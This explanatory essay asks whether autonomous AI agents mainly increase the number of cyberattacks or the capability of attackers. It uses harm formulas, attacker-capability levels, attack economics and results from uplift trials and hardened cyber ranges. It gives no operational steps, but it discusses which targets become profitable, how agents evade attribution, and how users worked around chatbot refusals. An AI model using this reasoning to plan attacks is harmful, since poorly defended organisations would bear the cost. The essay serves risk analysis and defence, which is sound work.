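# Do autonomous AI agents mainly multiply cyberattacks or make attackers more capable?

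## What does it mean to set more attacks against more capable attackers?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into or disrupt computer systems without the owner's permission. Many attackers want money, which they get by stealing data to sell or by locking a company's files and demanding a ransom. Governments attack to spy and sometimes to sabotage. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, and the hardest parts required rare skills. AI agents can now do much of this work. They are AI models that use software tools and take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

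Autonomous AI agents could change the threat of cyberattacks in two ways. Attackers might do more of what they already do, so that companies, hospitals and households face many more attacks of ordinary quality. Or some attackers might carry out operations they couldn't before, such as sabotaging a power station. Both can happen at once, but they may cause different kinds of harm and call for different responses. They are also easy to confuse, because the same help from an AI can count as either, depending on whether one looks at a single attacker or at all attacks together.

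### Stages, agents and uplift

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributing experts, gives a simple version. The attacker picks a target and looks for weaknesses, then builds and deploys the means of attack, and finally keeps a foothold inside the system to steal data or destroy things. A widely used framework from the American non-profit MITRE divides the work into 14 "tactics", including getting in, gaining higher privileges, moving from one machine to the next and carrying the stolen data out. A simple attack skips many of these, while a state's operation may go through some of them several times.

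A chatbot acts as an adviser in this chain. It explains a method or writes code, and a person then has to judge the answer, run the code, interpret any errors and ask the next question. An agent runs the code itself, reads the result and picks the next step. This is called autonomous execution, and it matters most for people who could not have judged the chatbot's answer. The degree of autonomy varies. In the first reported espionage campaign run largely by an AI, which a developer disclosed in November 2025, the model did 80 to 90% of the work and humans made the critical decisions.

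Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. One person can't attempt the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so experiments compare groups. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, half of the participants had AI tools for a set of hacking tasks and the other half, the control group, had none. News reports often omit this comparison. A criminal's use of AI in a break-in is evidence of uplift only if he would have done worse without it, and many criminals were already succeeding without AI.

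### The harm formula

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat the yearly harm from one type of attack as the product of four factors:

**yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That gives 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $20 million of harm. If AI doubles the number of gangs, the harm doubles to $40 million. The harm also doubles if the number of gangs stays the same but their success rate rises to 10%. You can't tell from the total which change took place, but people defending networks would notice the difference, because more gangs would mean 4,000 attempts with 5% succeeding, while better gangs would mean 2,000 attempts with 10% succeeding.

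The volume of attacks is the number of actors times the number of attempts each one makes. Murray and colleagues define *volume uplift* as that product with AI divided by the same product without it. They define *efficacy uplift* as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and treat it as a sign of the quality of attacks. Damage per success is harder to classify, because it rises both when attackers extract more from the same victims, which may take no extra skill, and when they move on to larger and better defended ones. The researchers call that move *target uplift*, which has no simple equation, and look for it by comparing pairs of scenarios, such as ransomware against small firms and ransomware by the same class of attacker against large firms.

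Sophistication is the difficulty of the operations an attacker can complete, given the skill, resources and defences involved. No single factor in the formula measures it, so efficacy uplift would be a poor measure on its own. If a gang became twice as good and switched from attacking dental practices to attacking banks, its success rate might stay the same or even fall, because banks defend themselves better. Another gang's success rate might rise only because it got better at attacking dental practices.

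Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker must complete every step in a scenario, so they calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances for the separate steps, each conditional on the step before. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real attacks can partly succeed. If an attack has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it succeeds about 11% of the time. Raising the chance for each step to 90% increases that to about 35%, so modest help at every step can triple the success rate.

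If an attacker has no chance of completing one step, the whole attack fails, however good the rest of it is. Many beginners can write a convincing email, for example, but have no idea what to do once they are inside. If an agent fills that gap, someone who would never have tried an attack now tries one. The formula counts him as an additional actor, so the AI's contribution of skill appears as an increase in volume. The division between the factors also depends partly on how failures are recorded. When an attacker fails completely at the preparatory stages, Murray and colleagues sometimes record fewer attempts rather than a lower chance of success.

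### Two senses of "more sophisticated"

The phrase "AI makes attackers more sophisticated" is ambiguous, as the beginner with an agent shows. He can now do what a middling hacker does, so he is more capable than before, but everyone else sees one more middling attack. If a thousand people do the same, AI has made each of them more capable, yet the hardest attack that anyone can carry out is no harder than it was.

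The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security) that the gap between skill and ability was widening before AI. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, an attack that required skill. "Script kiddies" ran tools that other people had written, with little understanding of what the tools did. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI to push this much further. He also worries about who the new attackers will be, because long training tends to instil a professional code along with the skill, and people who get the ability without the training often belong to no community that could restrain them.

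AI raises the floor when it brings unskilled actors up to a level that others had already reached, and raises the ceiling when it makes possible attacks that even the best actors could not carry out before. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a rising floor in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They reused the challenges from the earlier RAND study, the harder of which had defeated nearly everyone, including technically trained people with 2025 chatbots. An agent running on publicly available models solved every challenge in under an hour, with prompts that showed no real knowledge of security. These were prepared exercises on passive systems, so the result shows who can now do such things but leaves open whether anything new has become possible. The trade publication SC Media draws the general conclusion from recent criminal cases that AI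 raises the floor but not the ceiling.

AI can also help attackers who are between the least and most skilled. A competent criminal gang that reaches the level of an intelligence agency was already far more skilled than a novice, and it still does nothing that agencies couldn't do before. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects the largest gains in this middle range. Such groups know enough to check and use what an AI produces, but previously lacked the resources to match the speed and scale of the best attackers. Their rise would mean more attacks of a quality that used to be rare, which could be described about equally well as "more attacks" or "more capable attackers". It is more useful to ask which level people reach and how many of them reach it.

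### A scale of attackers

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) created a scale of attacker capability while studying how AI companies could protect their models from theft. It has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions, and Murray and colleagues give at least one typical attack for each level.

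| Level | Comparable effort | Budget, up to | Who operates at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Many hobbyists | Phishing: messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Buying stolen passwords, taking data and extorting the owner |
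| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders | Ransomware against a company |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Sabotage of an energy or water facility |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | Espionage against a government or its defence industry |

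The levels describe operations rather than actors, so a capable group is working at OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks. Each level includes the capacities of all lower levels. The levels are unevenly spaced, with the budget growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3.

The scale combines money, people, expertise and existing access into a single ranking, which is reasonable as long as they tend to go together, but agents may separate them. The definitions compare an operation with what a team of a given size could do, so one person whose agents did the work of ten professionals over several months would be running something close to an OC3 operation, perhaps on an OC2 budget. The higher levels are harder to reach this way. OC4 operations rely on legal cover and the interception of communications networks, and OC5 operations on access that a state has built up over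 decades. An agent as good as the best living hacker would not provide any of these by itself. How much an attacker needs them depends on the target, which is often overlooked in claims about small groups gaining "state-level ability".

The levels also differ in frequency. By RAND's definition, the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. A few hundred extra attacks would barely change the total at OC1, but at OC4 they would be more like adding another leading cyber power.

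### Total harm and catastrophic harm

Aggregate harm is the sum of losses from all attacks in a period. Adding up the formula's results for each type of attack gives the expected aggregate harm. Catastrophic harm comes from a single event, or a linked set of events, whose losses, such as mass casualties or national disruption, go far beyond those of ordinary incidents.

Expected losses can hide the difference between more attacks and more capable attackers. Ten thousand attacks that cost $50,000 each add up to $500 million a year, which is also the average annual loss from a $50 billion event with a 1% chance of happening each year. Doubling the number of small attacks raises expected annual losses by $500 million but doesn't change the chance of the $50 billion event, provided the extra attackers could not have caused it. Doubling the chance of that event raises expected losses by the same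 amount, but recorded losses would look the same in nearly every year.

Volume could therefore account for most of the total harm while capability determines the risk of catastrophe. Murray and colleagues leave out hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure because hobbyists generally cannot carry them out. If that is right, ten times as many hobbyists at the same level of capability would still pose no such threat. But volume can raise the risk of catastrophe when each attempt has some chance of success. RAND points out that at least one success becomes more likely as the number of operations at a given level grows. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Many ordinary attacks through the same flaw in widely used software could also add up to a linked event on a national scale.

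### The main positions

One view is that AI mainly makes existing methods faster and cheaper. CSIS calls the change one "in timelines, not in type", and Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, before that year's strongest models appeared. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos*, a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, compares the technology to machines that replace labour and argues that the leading cyber powers already had similar capabilities, at greater expense.

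Others think that AI is giving individuals and small groups abilities that once required an elite team or a state. Schneier on Security describes models that can break into networks and destroy systems with little detailed direction. In a 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic puts Mythos Preview, an early version of its model, close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. If small groups can rent or download a model that skilled, they no longer have to recruit experts.

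A third view is that AI does both and that the distinction is breaking down. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of growing "speed, scale, and sophistication". *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, offers a reason why these might rise together. It argues that defenders have long relied on "attacker scarcity", meaning that sophisticated operations took rare expertise and a lot of time, which limited how many targets faced one. If agents make that expertise widely available, the number of sophisticated attacks can grow in the way that only the number of crude ones could before.

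## Why would cheaper attack labour mean more attacks, better attacks or both?

The scarcity of attackers depends partly on price, because skilled people choose the few operations that pay best. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research worked out these economics long before AI agents existed, and his analysis helps predict what happens when skilled labour becomes cheap.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

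Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, asked why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic security. His answer starts from how an attack's cost grows with the number of people targeted. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes work on each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost.

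This lets spammers reach far more people. One campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If it only broke even, the same money would have paid someone on the minimum wage to spend an hour on each of 386 people. In an experiment that Herley cites, targeted phishing emails fooled 72% of people and generic ones 16%, but a success rate 4.5 times as high can't make up for an audience 900,000 times smaller. A targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average and a way to recognise them. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker looking for rich people ignores nearly everyone.

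Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that an attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, because some people use the name as their password, but that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Many people with poor security were safe mainly because attacking them would have cost more than it earned.

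### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money should go ahead only if

**chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attempt**

The value here is what the attacker can extract, which may be far less than the victim loses. According to Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), the WannaCry attack of 2017 caused more than $4 billion of damage and brought in about $250,000 in ransoms. The cost includes finding the victim and turning access into money, as Herley's later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) stresses. Income from successful attempts also has to cover the cost of failed ones.

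An attack breaks even when the target's value equals the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds. If an attempt costs $5,000, only targets worth more than $50,000 are profitable to attack. If it costs $50, any target worth more than $500 is profitable. The number of targets this adds depends on how value is distributed among them. If ten times as many targets are worth over $5,000 as over $50,000, and the same pattern continues down to $500, the lower cost makes a hundred times as many targets profitable.

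The $50 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz ran agents on hacking challenges that would typically cost close to $100,000 with human researchers, and Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) puts the agents' model costs at under $50. The agents solved nine of ten challenges modelled on real attacks. These were controlled scenarios with clear targets, and the figure excludes a criminal's other costs. Still, one real campaign against about 1,200 websites cost about $5,000 in total.

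Cheaper labour can also improve the attack on a given target. Take a company from which a criminal could extract $1 million, and suppose he can choose between a quick attempt and a thorough one, with people or with agents at a hundredth of the price:

| Attempt | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost and profit with people | Cost and profit with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1% | $10,000 | $5,000; gains $5,000 | $50; gains $9,950 |
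| Thorough | 5% | $50,000 | $100,000; loses $50,000 | $1,000; gains $49,000 |

An attacker who has to pay people makes only a quick attempt on a company, because a thorough attack would lose money. Cheaper agents make the thorough attack worthwhile, so the company faces a better attack than before, though one the attacker could always have mounted at a loss. A fall in price can therefore raise both the number and the quality of the attacks people face without making attackers capable of anything new.

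The richest targets were already worth attacking by hand. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. At a 10% chance of success, a $15 million ransom would justify spending up to $1.5 million on the attempt. Companies like these must therefore have relied on their defences and on the shortage of people who could get past them, rather than on the price of labour. Cheap labour mainly adds less lucrative targets, though it also changes how often and how thoroughly attackers try the richest ones.

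### Breadth and depth together

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that, with language models, criminals no longer have to choose between a crude attack on many people and a careful one on a few. They describe the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers concentrated on popular software. Studying each victim took too long, so they also made money in ways that work on almost anyone, such as locking all of a victim's files.

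The researchers tested both halves of the argument. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe. In the other test, a model read the emails of 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron and worked out that one was having an affair with a colleague, though nobody had told it to look for affairs. A criminal could use this for blackmail, which might earn more than holding the same person's files for ransom.

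Neither attack would have been profitable in 2025. Checking the extensions cost $270, when companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for a flaw of the main type found. Reading all the Enron emails with the model that spotted the affair would have cost several thousand dollars. Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall. A small model was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in the emails, at less than a hundredth of the price. They also assumed that models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and so would do little for the most capable attackers. The models of 2026 have made that assumption out of date, so AI could lead to better attacks to a greater extent than they expected.

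*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "convergence of breadth and depth". It argues that an agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker, because an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt can keep trying after many failures. At $50 an attempt, attacking a $50,000 target is profitable even if only one attempt in 500 succeeds. An agent that reports flaws that don't exist would be a serious problem for a bank's own software team, but a criminal would only waste some attempts.

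This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it assumes that failed attacks do the attacker almost no harm. Herley points out that very large-scale attacks are easy to notice and alert both defenders and rival criminals. Agents may weaken this effect by writing a different attack for each victim, since many defences rely on recognising patterns seen before. But thousands of failed attempts would still leave traces, and defenders who learn from them make later attacks less likely to succeed.

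Attackers also have to find the victims who will pay, which is much easier if agents make each attempt cheaper. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed to make money. He must therefore find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest, which is very hard. If the cost of an attempt falls a hundredfold, he needs only one success in 2,000, and a trait five times as common is enough.

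### Why poorly defended organisations are the most exposed

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, install security fixes late and employ few security staff. Many organizations fit this description. They cite British government figures from 2025 showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second check besides the password) and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

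The break-even condition explains why such firms could get away with weak security. Suppose a dental practice is worth $5,000 to a criminal and half of all attempts to attack it would succeed. The expected gain from an attempt is $2,500, so nobody tries when an attempt costs $5,000. When it costs $50, the average profit is $2,450. An equally valuable practice with better protection, where one attempt in 200 succeeds, would bring in only $25 on average and still not be worth attacking. Security therefore affects whether a practice faces this kind of attack when labour is cheap, but it made no difference when labour was expensive.

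Murphy and Stone think that many firms spend little on security because they don't expect an attack, and that this used to be fairly reasonable. A year without an attack gives managers no reason to raise the budget, so they may not notice that attacks have become more likely until they suffer one. Large firms can be in the same position. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax missed one application when it installed a fix for a known flaw. Attackers got in two months later, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Agents would also give firms less time to react, because they can turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack faster.

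The most exposed organisations won't necessarily lose the most money. The experts consulted by Murray and colleagues largely agreed that a ransom depends more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's skill, so even a very good attack on a small firm yields a small ransom. The risk to others can be larger than the victim's own loss. Zhuo and colleagues warn that neglected devices and minor web services may give attackers a way into more sensitive systems connected to them.

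### What still limits the number of attacks

Labour is only part of the cost of an attack. Suppose $500 of the original $5,000 went on other things. If labour becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to $545 rather than $50, and at a 10% chance of success the attacker needs targets worth at least $5,450. As labour gets cheaper, the number of attacks depends more on the remaining costs.

Infrastructure is one of these costs. Criminals need servers, accounts and often networks of infected machines. Agents can set up and run much of this, which may matter more than help with hacking. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe "boring" logistical work, such as administration and customer management, as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. Most criminals already use ready-made tools, so a lack of coding skill holds them back less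 than outsiders tend to think. The researchers drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that AI had so far changed little except in trades that were already highly automated, such as running fake accounts. Their study came out in March 2026, before the strongest models of that year. Agents can't do much about shortages of infrastructure, and gangs that expand at the same time will compete for the same infected machines and hosting.

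The risk of arrest also deters people, and agents probably reduce it. Investigators identify attackers partly by their habits, such as the hours they work and the tools they reuse, and Murphy and Stone expect agents to hide many of these clues. Organised romance scams rely on staff who spend weeks winning a victim's trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which draws on interviews with insiders, notes that replacing these workers with software spreads an operation out and makes it less vulnerable to police raids. But agents don't remove the money trail, and someone who attacks a thousand firms gives the police many cases to compare.

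Negotiating with each victim used to take a person's time, and reports of overloaded extortion gangs suggest that it still can. Agents can do much of this work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes cases in which models interpreted stolen data, helped to profile victims and wrote extortion messages while people kept control of the overall aims. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, expected gangs to use language models for "customer support", which means answering victims' questions about how to pay. The scam syndicates had not fully automated their scams by late 2025. All 34 insiders interviewed in one part of the scam study mentioned daily use of AI, but none reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people.

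Getting hold of the money is harder to automate. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) draws a more general conclusion from fraud on online platforms, that organised fraudsters can't combine large scale, low cost and many separate outlets for the money. Fake accounts get cheaper in bulk, but every new bank account or mule needs its own recruitment and identity check. A gang that saves money by using only a few outlets is easier to detect.

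He and Loh acknowledge that the limit weakens where criminals can cash out through cryptocurrency services with lax checks. This exception matters because ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency. Agents might also make it easier to recruit money mules. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace, launched in February 2026, where agents can hire people for physical tasks. The marketplace had a reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. A hired mule would still have to get past the bank's checks.

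Agents make attackers' competition for victims worse. Herley observes that independent attackers "collide" when they go after the same people, which lowers the return for each. If five gangs break into one company in the same month, the company is unlikely to pay five full ransoms. Stolen passwords and infected computers also lose value as more come onto the market. Attempts could therefore grow much faster than criminal income, until the expected profit on a typical target is close to zero.

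Finally, defenders can automate too. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) shows that attacks stop paying once defenders block a share greater than 1 − cost/value, where cost is the cost of an attempt and value is the value of the target. For a $50,000 target and a $5,000 attempt, blocking 90% of attempts is enough. If an attempt costs $50, the same deterrent requires blocking 99.9%, which lets through one attempt in a thousand instead of one in ten. Automated defence may achieve this for companies that adopt it quickly, but trailing-edge organisations are slow to adopt new defences. In the economic model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), part of what attackers gain from AI is the ability to wear down defences, which is worth more when there are more defences to wear down. A defender's spending on AI can therefore give attackers a reason to invest more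 as well.

Most of these limits apply to attackers who want money. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital or a power grid doesn't have to negotiate a ransom or recruit money mules, and isn't affected if rivals have made stolen passwords worthless. The job may be nearly done once he controls the system. The difficulty of cashing out restrains theft and extortion but not sabotage, and it is the limit that agents do least to ease. Saboteurs still have to get into systems that may be well defended, and they risk arrest or retaliation.

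## How much do agents add to a beginner and to an expert in controlled tests?

Cheap labour for attacks matters only if agents can do the work and unskilled people can get them to do it. Most of the evidence comes from "capture the flag" exercises, in which organisers build a computer system with weaknesses and hide a piece of text, the flag, that players can reach only by breaking in.

### What chatbots added

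The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the RAND trial to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people eight hours to attempt three chains of challenges, each amounting to a complete attack. Some participants were novices and others had technical training. The tasks included exploiting operating systems and finding software flaws. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could consult leading chatbots of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

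On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and the share of technical participants who finished was 5 points higher. These differences were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. An 18-point gain would be large, but the trial was too small to show whether it was real. For example, if each group had 40 novices and 40% of those without AI finished, the margin of error would be about 22 points either way, and the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to a doubling of the success rate.

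The harder chains are more informative. Hardly anyone with a chatbot completed them, so chatbots can't have raised the completion rate much for anyone in the trial.

Novices got most of their help on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding", meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Novices who finished a challenge with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those who finished without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who gave up. Half of the participants with AI also met at least one refusal from its safeguards, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

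### What changed when the AI did the work

In tests by Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, solved each of these challenges in under an hour, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. All the challenges together cost less than $20 in model fees, and the researchers stepped in only when processes hung. They conclude that by April 2026 anyone able to install Claude Code could do what people with a chatbot and eight hours had almost never managed.

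That conclusion goes beyond what the test measured, because the test had no new participants. The researchers ran the agent themselves, kept security knowledge out of their prompts, and inferred from the agent's performance what a novice could do with it. A beginner might still give up during installation or fail to notice that the agent had gone wrong. In at least one attack, a model also used what a different model had already done to the target.

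Even so, there is good reason to expect an agent that carries out the steps to help a beginner much more than a chatbot that only gives advice. If a beginner misreads an error, the chatbot's next answer will address the wrong problem, while an agent can try a dozen alternatives in the time he would take to describe the error. This fits the first trial, where explanations helped novices start an attack but helped them less in its later stages.

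But the follow-up replaced both chatbots with an agent and 2025 models with 2026 ones, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A contest between agents and professionals provides better evidence on that point.

### Agents against professional testers

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten of these professionals and several agents test a university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines, firewalls and regular security updates. The professionals were paid $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers also built their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent assigns tasks to others, and counted only its first ten hours of work. They scored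 each flaw for its technical difficulty and its severity.

The software around the model made a great difference. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, but only two in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it came last in a simpler research agent. GPT-5 was also one of the chatbots that had helped RAND's participants so little. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the models of 2025 could apparently already do much more than people could get out of them by asking questions.

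A second version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It did so by finding serious flaws more than by finding difficult ones:

| Contestant | Difficulty score | Severity score | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 67.4 | 44 | 13 of 13 |
| Best version of ARTEMIS | 41.2 | 54 | 9 of 11 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 24.2 | 29 | 6 of 11 |

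Two of the ten professionals scored higher than the best agent for difficulty, and eight made no false reports. The agents also had trouble with graphical interfaces. But some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. Late-2025 agents therefore looked like cheap, fairly good testers that attackers could run in large numbers, which would increase the volume of attacks more than their sophistication. The models in the contest are now more than a year old.

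Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent could replace a professional. They didn't give the professionals agents, so the study didn't measure how much better the best tester would have done with an agent.

### How long an attack can agents sustain?

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill, while a serious attack takes many steps over hours or weeks. AISI measures progress towards such attacks in two ways.

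One measure is how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model can usually complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, defines this "time horizon" as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

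Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could no longer measure them properly. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI estimated the human times for most of its tasks instead of timing people. But these problems cast more doubt on the exact horizon than on the conclusion that the best models were too capable for the test by the spring of 2026.

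AISI also tests models by having them attack simulated company networks, called ranges, from start to finish. The model begins with access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

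| Range | Results published | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
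| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

No model had finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that Sperisen and colleagues used, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. A model can thus solve everything that RAND's participants could not and still fail halfway through a longer attack.

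Multiplying the chances for separate steps helps explain how models went from never finishing to finishing often within a few months. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, completing 3 attacks in 10 would require about 96% per step, and completing 6 in 10 would require about 98%. (With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could itself be chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.)

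A patient attacker can also get further with the same model by paying for more attempts at each obstacle. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports that each doubling of the computing budget adds roughly the same amount of progress through a cyber range. AISI saw no plateau.

The price of an attempt is low and falling. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, and because it is an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it without the developer watching. On this range, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months.

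### Which doubts about long attacks still hold?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could help at many stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a whole one. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* lists the failures they described: agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and could not recover from simple errors without human help. Bengio and colleagues also noted that agents in general fail more often as tasks get longer.

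The Zero Energy results show that this judgement no longer holds for the best models. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The builders of earlier ranges had planted a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this range had stronger security and no planted route, and that the two models broke in without human help. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

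*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median time and cost for a successful attack of 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). An agent that lost track of its work or stalled at simple errors could not have succeeded 12 times out of 12. Twelve attempts are a small sample, compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be high for an attack this long.

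Reliability still depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt. In a separate test by the consultancy Booz Allen, described in *The Offensive Frontier*, only one of 18 models completed a full attack, though many others managed parts of one. Criminals who rely on cheaper or older models would therefore still run into many of the failures that Bengio and colleagues described, at least until those models become as reliable.

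Bengio and colleagues also wrote that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Their statement was about real-world incidents, so results on a test range cannot confirm or refute it.

### Targets that don't fight back

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower test networks had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy was harder, with software that automatically blocked some suspicious activity, but no person or AI investigated or responded to alerts. The median attack took 15 hours, which would have given a security team time to notice it and cut the attacker off, though it is unknown whether a team would have noticed.

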